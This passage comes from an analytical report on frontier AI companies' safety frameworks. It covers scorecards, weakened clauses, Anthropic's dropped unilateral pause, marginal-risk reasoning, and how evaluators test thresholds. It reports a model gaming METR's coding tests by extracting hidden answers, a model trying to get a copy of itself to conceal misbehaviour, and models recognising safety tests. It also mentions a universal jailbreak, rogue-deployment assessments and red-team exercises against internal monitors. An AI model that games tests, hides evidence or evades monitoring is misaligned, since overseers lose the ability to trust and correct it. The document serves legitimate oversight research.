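Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each scorecard measures. They scored only the wording of the frameworks. Meta's framework commits the company more explicitly to identifying how its models could cause harm and to monitoring them after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". But Meta's lead in the study is tiny and comes entirely from governance, where both companies score below the median.

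AI Lab Watch and the Index are based on a wider range of evidence, including safety research. One AI Lab Watch category is planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities appear soon. In a July 2025 copy of the site, Google DeepMind scored 26% in this category, the highest of the seven companies, and Meta scored 0%. In the Index, Google DeepMind's largest leads over Meta are in information sharing (B- versus D+) and current harms (C versus D-). Readers can learn little from either of those grades about what Meta has committed to in writing.

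However, wider evidence doesn't fully explain the Index's grades for frameworks, because its panel used SaferAI's own indicators for those grades and still put Google DeepMind one step ahead. This may be because the panel read newer documents. The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta and Google DeepMind had both updated their frameworks, and credits Meta with provisions on loss of control.

SaferAI and the panel also judged similar facts differently. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for having a Safety Advisory Group, because the criterion is whether a company has a committee that advises management on risk. The panel criticised OpenAI because its leadership can overrule that group. Both judgements are fair. A committee with no power could satisfy SaferAI's criterion, although SaferAI separately scores whether anyone can challenge management, and OpenAI got only 50% on that.

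Scorecards can differ even on what seems to be the same subject. In the July 2025 copy of AI Lab Watch, xAI scored 28% for sharing information about risks and Google DeepMind scored 13%. Five months later, the Index gave both companies a C for information sharing. But the Index's domain also covers matters such as whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models and how it engages with proposed regulation. Because category names can mislead, anyone comparing two scorecards has to compare their indicators.

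### What the scores cannot show

Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. A company could earn marks for promising an audit and then hire an auditor who lacks the expertise or independence to find problems. It could also raise its score by copying its rivals' best clauses without changing how it builds or tests its models.

A score for wording also can't show whether a company keeps its promises. The Index partly addresses this by looking at published test results, incidents, and how companies have treated whistleblowers. But the Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information and assumes that companies' official reports are truthful. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose enough.

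Neither scorecard shows how closely independent graders would agree. For SaferAI, one researcher first marked three of the dimensions and another marked governance. Two colleagues then reviewed all the marks, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This should make the marks more consistent, but it doesn't show how much two people's marks would differ if they worked separately. The team could find out by having two researchers mark every framework alone and publishing how often they agreed before any discussion.

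Some of the study's marks suggest that graders could easily disagree. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all scored 50% for their commitments to halt development. OpenAI firmly promises to halt at the Critical level, while xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". OpenAI lost marks because it doesn't address withdrawing a model already on sale, but a grader who strictly applied the rule against discretionary language might still have put xAI lower. The study also uses Google DeepMind's "may be updated if deemed necessary" as its example of vague phrasing, yet the sentence containing that phrase earned the company 75% for monitoring whether its safeguards still work, the highest mark of the twelve companies. The other frameworks may offer even less on that subject.

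The Index averages its reviewers' grades, which hides disagreement. A company that gets three Cs averages 2.0, and so does one that gets an A, a C and an F. Small panels also make the grades sensitive to individual reviewers. On a panel of three, one reviewer changing a C to a B would raise the average by a third of a point, which is about the gap between Google DeepMind's and Meta's scores on safety frameworks.

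Tests of the models themselves produce another order. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that compares how models behave on 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Two of Google's other models did best on a benchmark that tests whether instructions hidden in a document can hijack a model, with failure rates of 2.3% and 2.5%.

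A company's rank can therefore depend on which of its models the testers chose and what they tested for. These results also don't show whether a company would hold back a dangerous model. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Its co-founder Zico Kolter became chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in 2024, so OpenAI's good result would be more convincing if a group without that connection reproduced it.

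## How wording has changed between versions

A scorecard covers a framework as it stood on one day. Companies revise these documents, some of them several times a year, and a promise that scored well in one version can be missing from the next. Anyone can track these changes by comparing two versions clause by clause.

A reader can compare two versions of each clause by checking which actions would break each version. The clause is looser if some action breaks only the old wording, firmer if some action breaks only the new wording, and only reworded if the same actions break both. The reader can then look for the company's reason for the change.

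Some changes make a threshold firmer in one respect and looser in another. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had a threshold for novel biological weapons whose damage could go "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The current version is firmer on damage because it covers weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. But it is looser on the model's role. Under version 3.0, a model only had to be able to "significantly help" a team, while under the current version it must be able to replace a world-leading specialist, and a model can be a great help without being able to do that.

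### xAI and Google DeepMind

xAI and Google DeepMind updated their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were grading them, so the researchers could compare the versions. The table lists the main changes they found, all of which they counted as weakenings. The marks in the last column are based on the test above, not on the researchers' judgment.

| Clause | Earlier wording | Later wording | Mark |
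|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: outside testing | External red teams test the safeguards | xAI "may" give red teams unredacted versions of its publications | Looser |
| xAI: law enforcement | Notify "immediately" | "we may notify" | Looser |
| Google DeepMind: AI research threshold | Acceleration "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | Acceleration "from historical rates" | Looser |
| Google DeepMind: biological and similar weapons | Names kinds of help, such as with "dual-use scientific protocols" | "uplift in reference scenarios" | Mixed |
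| Google DeepMind: cyberattacks | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition | Looser |
| Google DeepMind: safety cases | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Looser |
| Google DeepMind: who reviews | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" | Looser |
| Google DeepMind: competitors | No clause | Risk relative to competitors can justify a deployment | Looser |

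The most significant commitment xAI dropped was to outside testing. In February 2025 the company committed to having external red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) test its safeguards. By August it said only that it might show such teams some documents. It also changed "would" to "may" in several other places. A company that says it "may notify" the police can wait a month or never call without breaking its commitment.

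The February text was a draft, so xAI could argue that it never adopted the firmer promises. But it had published them, and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes. xAI had not restored the promises by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute still listed the August 2025 text as xAI's latest framework.

Google DeepMind's new wording for AI research removes a number and a fixed period for comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI progressed at a rate of 1 from 2020 to 2024, 1.6 in 2025 and 2.4 in 2026. Progress in 2026 was then 2.4 times as fast as in 2020–2024, more than the doubling in the old wording, but only 1.5 times as fast as in 2025. Both comparisons use "historical rates", so the company could choose whichever suited it. The old clause introduced the doubling with "e.g.", which made it an example rather than a limit, but outsiders knew from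 it which years to compare. Anthropic kept such a period in version 3.0 of its framework, which measured acceleration against progress from 2018 to 2024.

The change to the councils makes it harder to find out who made a decision. Version 2.0 listed the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The "and/or" left some doubt about which would act, but a journalist or investigator had three bodies to ask. Version 3.0 refers instead to the "appropriate governance function", which could be almost any internal group.

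Google DeepMind published version 3.1 in April 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, it still refers to an "appropriate governance function", still says that safety cases "may" be updated, and describes all its thresholds in words, so it restores neither the councils nor the doubling. The Institute also found no audit function.

Google DeepMind's framework also covers more dangers than it did in version 2.0, but in terms that outsiders find harder to check. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with adding harmful manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models. Version 3.1 has a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, and "alert thresholds" that warn when a model may soon reach a more dangerous level. It also allows outside deployment "only after" the governance function judges the remaining risk acceptable.

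### The end of Anthropic's unilateral pause

A pause commitment could hurt a company more than any other clause in a framework, because the company may have to stop work while its rivals continue. Anthropic made the best-known pause commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

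Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended that promise. Anthropic still recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry, but wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Version 3.0 defined these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

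- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

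Neither promise covers the situation that worries critics most. Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model in March, and a rival with weak safeguards is likely to have one in May. Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, and its competitors aren't all careful, so it has not promised to delay. Uncertainty also makes a pause less likely, because both promises depend on evidence about other companies' private work. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack enough information to tell whether either promise applies.

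#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic published its reasons the same day. One was that its thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but those results were ambiguous too, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the unclear evidence persuaded few people.

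Anthropic also gave a political reason, writing that governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth and that safety had gained little traction at the US federal level. It also argued that one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. For example, it cited a RAND report which found that the strongest of the report's five security levels was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

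These reasons don't all support the change equally well. Ambiguity explains why the thresholds failed to persuade others, but Anthropic had handled it by applying the stronger safeguards whenever it was unsure, and could have continued to. The RAND example is stronger, since a promise to pause until a company meets an impossible standard is a promise to stop indefinitely. A critic could reply that stopping was the point of the promise. That leaves the argument about competition, to which Anthropic added that a developer that stopped alone would lose its ability to do safety research.

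Anthropic also explained why it rejected an easier option, which was to keep the pause in writing but define the higher safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It judged that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Outsiders would have found that change much harder to notice than the one Anthropic made.

#### What replaced the pause

Anthropic replaced the pause with the Frontier Safety Roadmap and the Risk Reports. It may change the Roadmap's goals, but says it will try not to lower a goal simply because the company failed to reach it. It keeps old Roadmaps online, so readers can check whether a goal has been lowered.

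In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two goals by launching its planned security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both goals were modest. Launching a project is much easier than making it work, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects under way.

Risk Reports matter more than the Roadmap because Anthropic must use them to discuss any gap between its own protections and what it recommends for the industry. It must also disclose when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. These requirements don't prevent a release, but they would make it harder for Anthropic to release a dangerous model without disclosing the danger.

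Later revisions made some of this firmer. Version 3.2, from 29 April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In the current policy, Anthropic also says it would strongly consider a pause in situations that version 3.0's list of commitments about competitors did not mention. But Anthropic hasn't restored the unilateral pause, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the appendix that ties its commitments to competitors.

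#### How others judged the change

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, stressed that Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment but had not lowered any existing safeguard. Customers and the public therefore had the same protection immediately after the change, but they lost a promise about more dangerous future models.

Much of the argument since has been about what the old promise meant. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defends Anthropic's right to revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Its writer, an Anthropic employee, had pushed for the change for about a year and led the rewrite. A critic replied in the comments that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as conditional on what other companies did, and called the move from an unconditional to a conditional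 policy "massive".

The old text gives each side some support. Its opening statement, quoted above, contains no condition about competitors. But the same version, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, also said that Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. A careful reader could have found this exception, but most people probably understood the text as a firm promise, as would anyone who read only the summary.

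### Pause commitments at the other companies

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported in its AI Safety Index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. The finding is well supported for Anthropic but less so for the other three, since the Institute's detailed discussion attributes the judgements on them to a single reviewer.

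OpenAI loosened its wording in April 2025, when it replaced its limit on "medium" scores with the "sufficiently minimize" rule. It also lets itself adjust its safeguards in response to competitors, which the reviewer objected to. OpenAI still commits to halting development at the Critical level, but only until the safeguards meet its own standard, so lowering that standard would end the halt sooner.

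The reviewer wrote that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, but METR had recorded conditions for halting both deployment and development in version 3.0. The two accounts can be reconciled, since METR counts stated intentions as well as firm promises, but a reader would need the old and new wording to judge which is more accurate. The Institute's summary of the reviewer's point doesn't compare them.

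Meta is the hardest to judge. Its new Advanced AI Scaling Framework came out in April 2026. The reviewer thought Meta had retreated on pausing, but again the summary quotes neither the old wording nor the new. Other parts of the document are firmer than before. It adds loss of control to the dangers Meta covers. It also names who makes decisions, which Google DeepMind stopped doing: the Chief AI Officer is responsible for approving deployments, and a Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the assessments.

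Axios reported the finding about pauses but printed no reply from any of the four companies. Anthropic had already made its case in February.

The Future of Life Institute noticed that some of these companies had meanwhile begun to speak in favour of a joint pause. Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But each wanted several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify. None offered to go first, and no company acting alone can break these statements as written. The companies also didn't specify what would trigger such a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

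### How marginal-risk clauses could lower standards

Marginal-risk clauses explain much of this change. In version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic defined a marginal-risk analysis as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" weakens this definition, because if three companies each treat the other two's risks as unavoidable, each can cite those risks and none has to reduce its own.

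An invented example shows how standards could then fall. Three companies have safeguards that let through 1% of attacks. Each company's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if the extra risk is "small", which each takes to mean no more than one percentage point worse than its weakest rival. The first company relaxes to 2%, the second to 3% and the third to 4%, which allows the first to go to 5%. After three rounds, the companies let through 8%, 9% and 10% of attacks. Every step follows the companies' rules as they interpret them, and the companies are never more than two percentage points apart.

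Whether this can happen depends on the clause's wording. If all three companies had OpenAI's rule, which requires safeguards more protective than the rival's, and each started by letting through 1% of attacks, none could relax its safeguards first. But if a fourth developer released an equally capable model that let through 20%, each of the three could relax to just under 20%, unless it judged that doing so would meaningfully increase overall risk.

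Anthropic relies on procedure instead. A Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements make any weakening of the safeguards visible and give others a chance to object, but they don't limit how far the safeguards may be weakened.

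#### The case for these clauses

Defenders argue that strict safeguards on one company's model do little good if attackers can use a rival's. This argument is persuasive when the rival's model is as capable and as easy to obtain, but much weaker when that model is slightly worse or when the company is guessing about an unreleased model.

The argument also depends on one company's restraint having little effect on the others. But Anthropic credits its original policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. If a firm promise can lead competitors to raise their standards, withdrawing one may both remove protection on the company's own models and encourage competitors to withdraw theirs.

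Anthropic's retreat can explain at most some of the weakening in other companies' frameworks, though one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers blamed it for that weakening. OpenAI added its clause on competitors in April 2025, and Google DeepMind's appeared in version 3.0, which was public by December. Both came before Anthropic dropped its pause in February 2026, so its decision can't have caused them. It may have influenced the documents that Google DeepMind and Meta published in April 2026, but nobody has shown that it did.

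### Telling learning from retreat

A company may loosen a clause because it learned that the old wording was a mistake or because it found the promise inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders can't easily tell which without a change log or stated reasons. They add that a company might loosen its public wording while keeping, or even tightening, its internal rules. This uncertainty matters most when a change comes shortly before a major release, when a company has the most to gain from a weaker promise.

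A change log removes part of the doubt by letting readers see what changed and judge the company's reasons. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record how it differs from the last. In its entry for version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic explained that it had lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing. It had also stopped using tests specified in advance because, it said, its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

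A log is still the company's own account. Anthropic introduced that update as "more flexible and nuanced", which could describe almost any loosening, so readers need the old text as well as the log. For example, version 3.0 promised unredacted Risk Reports to staff with regular clearance, while the current version promises them to at least 200 employees. A number is easier to check, but the new promise could cover fewer people if more than 200 have regular clearance.

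Reasons for a change are most useful when outsiders can check them. For example, anyone can look up whether RAND called its highest security level impossible for now. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for Google DeepMind's removal of the doubling, so outsiders have nothing to check. This doesn't prove that the company was retreating. Anthropic's long explanation for ending its pause gives critics specific claims to dispute, though it doesn't prove that the decision was right.

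### OpenAI's rewrite after the summer of 2026

The next large comparison will probably be between versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. After the breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework because its models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds, most of which date from 2023.

OpenAI's stated reason fits both explanations. Its staff wrote the Critical definitions before anyone had seen a model that met them, and they may now know much better what such a model can do. But a company whose models have started to reach a threshold also has an obvious motive to raise it. If the new definition of Critical excluded Astra, the model that OpenAI placed at that level in September, the clause would be looser even if the text around it were more detailed.

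If OpenAI rewrites the framework, readers can compare wording such as the commitment to halt development at Critical, the 2021 baseline for measuring uplift, and the duty to announce any safeguards relaxed because of a competitor. A rewrite could also restore the "dedicated workstream" for finding new categories of risk, which Stelling and colleagues point out was in the 2023 framework. At that time, OpenAI described its list of dangers as "almost certainly not exhaustive".

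OpenAI could settle much of the doubt by classifying Astra under both the old and new definitions and publishing both results. If the results differed, it could explain which evidence had changed its mind.

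## Whether tests and outside reviewers can establish that a threshold was crossed

A company can word a threshold exactly, keep that wording for years, and still be unable to tell whether its model has crossed it. A trial may include too few people to detect an effect, or a score may depend on how the testers count unusual results. Outsiders checking the company's decision face the same problem, usually with less information.

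### A biology trial that fits opposite conclusions

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran what they call the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with biology that people could misuse (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI models. Neither group was told how to do the tasks, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

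The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, cloning DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Suppose a company had promised stronger safeguards for any model that made novices twice as likely to succeed. In the trial, people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as those without it. But there were only nine successes in total, so the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI cutting novices' success rate by three-quarters, and also with AI more than doubling it, which would cross the threshold.

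Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than an equally precise registered result. The conclusion about the promise depends on which part of the interval the company uses.

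| A model crosses the threshold if | Core tasks | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The best estimate is 2 or more | Not crossed (0.79) | Not crossed (1.42) |
| The top of the interval is 2 or more | Crossed (2.62) | Crossed (2.62) |
| The bottom of the interval is 2 or more | Not crossed (0.24) | Not crossed (0.74) |

Whether the models cross a threshold also depends on the measure. In percentage points, the interval for the core tasks runs from about −9 to +6, so the models would stay below a 15-point threshold even at the top of the interval. For growing cells alone, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. That gap is about 14 points and the top of its interval is about 29, so the models would cross the same threshold if judged by the top of the interval. But no model could double novices' success rate on that task, because twice 55.3% is more than 100%.

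The trial produced some signs that AI helped. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with AI succeeded than of those without it, and people with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. A company could accurately cite the main result as reassurance, and a critic could just as accurately cite the results for individual steps as a warning.

The trial also does not show the most these models could have done. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Someone better at prompting might have got further. The trial is good evidence of what ordinary novices achieved, but a company that had promised to test its model's full ability would need other tests too.

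A larger trial would narrow the range. Researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as in this trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6%. But adding participants would not reduce the delay that Anthropic had complained of. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published results for models from the previous summer.

### One model, three scores

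Software tests are faster and cheaper than laboratory trials, but their results can be just as hard to interpret. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish such a task much faster. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

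In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests METR would use to grade it. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. The table compares the results with a hypothetical commitment to add safeguards once a model's horizon reaches 40 hours.

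| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Has the model reached 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No, unless the top of the interval counts |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes, unless the bottom of the interval counts |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

A company could settle which figure counts by choosing a method in advance, but each method has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for finding an answer rather than working one out. When METR excluded the cheating, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

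METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded that Sol didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but it depends on METR's judgement and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

### Whether Anthropic's progress has doubled

Anthropic defines its threshold for automated research partly as a doubling in the pace of AI progress. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that it didn't believe its models had reached this point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff.

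In a report published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* At that pace, Anthropic would make in one year the progress that used to take 22.8 months, about five weeks short of two years. However, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR also wrote that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before, which would be a full doubling of the pace.

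Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and wrote that the threshold looked to have "already been crossed". thezvi quotes her comment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed. The increase is clear only when unreleased models are included, and outsiders don't have those models' scores. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in its system card for Haiku 5.5, and METR attributed its own higher figure to the newer models in its data.

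The estimate also depends on Anthropic for the scores, which come from its own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and could overstate the real improvement. METR also thought that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow. If the normal pace were 20% higher than the one METR used, the speed-up would be about 1.6 instead of 1.9.

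Anthropic's threshold also requires that automated research plausibly explains much of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR acknowledged that readers therefore have to trust its judgement more than is ideal. METR gave little weight to one piece of evidence that did become public, an informal poll in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

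Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. This is a serious reason to withhold them from the public, but not from a second independent reviewer. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands against its policy.

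### Models that recognise tests

A test is less informative if the model can detect it. In early December 2026, OpenAI reported that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a headline on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already shown signs of suspecting that a conversation wasn't natural in about 13% of automated scenarios, as LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»* reported.

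A model that recognises when it is being tested can appear safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 13% of tests, testers will see it misbehave about 4.4% of the time, close to the true rate. If it recognises 90% of them, testers will see it misbehave 0.5% of the time and may conclude that it is ten times safer than it is. Testers may not know how often a model recognises a test, because it can do so without mentioning it.

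A low score on a test of dangerous abilities may show only that the model held back, which makes it harder for a company to establish that its model is below a threshold. A high score still shows that the model can do the task, provided it didn't cheat.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating was easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse problems. But OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If a later model seemed much better behaved, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR said that ordinary tests before release can't resolve this doubt, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

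### Treating a threshold as crossed when nobody can rule it out

Companies usually respond to this uncertainty with caution. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 after evaluators found that the model might be able to help novices make biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic also announced that it had "ruled out" the need for the next level of protection, ASL-4. OpenAI used similar reasoning in August 2026, when it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

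This approach gives the public more protection while the science is unsettled. Nobody has to prove that a model is dangerous if the company has already applied the stronger safeguards, so outsiders mainly need to check the cases in which a company claims to have shown that a model is below the threshold. That is difficult if the company hasn't said beforehand what evidence would be enough.

A company could, for example, commit to treating the "twice as likely" threshold as crossed unless the top of the 95% interval was below 2. In Hong and colleagues' trial the top was 2.62, so the company would have to add safeguards even though people with AI did slightly worse. Anyone could check this against the published figures, though the company might add safeguards to a model that is harmless.

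Caution is harder to sustain when the required response is severe. Adding classifiers costs a company much less than halting development. If a company had to halt whenever it couldn't rule out the highest threshold, poor tests alone could stop its work, so it would be tempted to accept weak evidence that the model was safe. This situation could easily arise. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes Anthropic's acceleration threshold of 2, so Anthropic would have to treat the threshold as crossed if it applied such a rule strictly.

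### What outside reviewers have been able to confirm

Outside experts can resolve some of these doubts, but only with access to the right system at the right time. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, after six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the Institute couldn't properly test the final version before release, so it couldn't confirm for itself that the fix worked.

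METR has gone further by reviewing the arguments in Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025). METR said afterwards that it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith on many points, and that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

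In March 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 generally represented the evidence clearly. Anthropic had also argued in February that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research. In its next review, in May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this.

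Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and that people tend to answer such questions inaccurately. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

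That later evidence helped METR judge the model in May, but it wasn't available when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. A company can therefore be right about a risk without having had good grounds for its decision. METR found a more important error in November, after reading public and private versions of the August Risk Report. It concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. People who read only the public version would have struggled to discover this.

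#### One exercise across four companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR reviewed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same period. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it highly robust against attempts to stop it.

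The companies couldn't veto the report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol that June, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR said it had made no changes it considered problematic as a result of OpenAI's review, but cautioned that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

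The four-company exercise still had large gaps. Any company could leave without METR disclosing it, so readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and withdrew. Companies could also redact private information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. Because METR depends on good relations with the companies, it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The report is therefore useful evidence about the industry, but weak evidence about which company had the best safeguards.

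Direct attacks on a company's safeguards can produce more specific findings. METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026, one on Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and one, with a Redwood Research employee, on OpenAI's. Both uncovered new vulnerabilities. Such an exercise can prove that a monitoring system has vulnerabilities, but not that it has none.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The two companies have since carried out the pledges differently.

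Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, an outside evaluator, had begun receiving employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the team has six people, with office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, in the lowest. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

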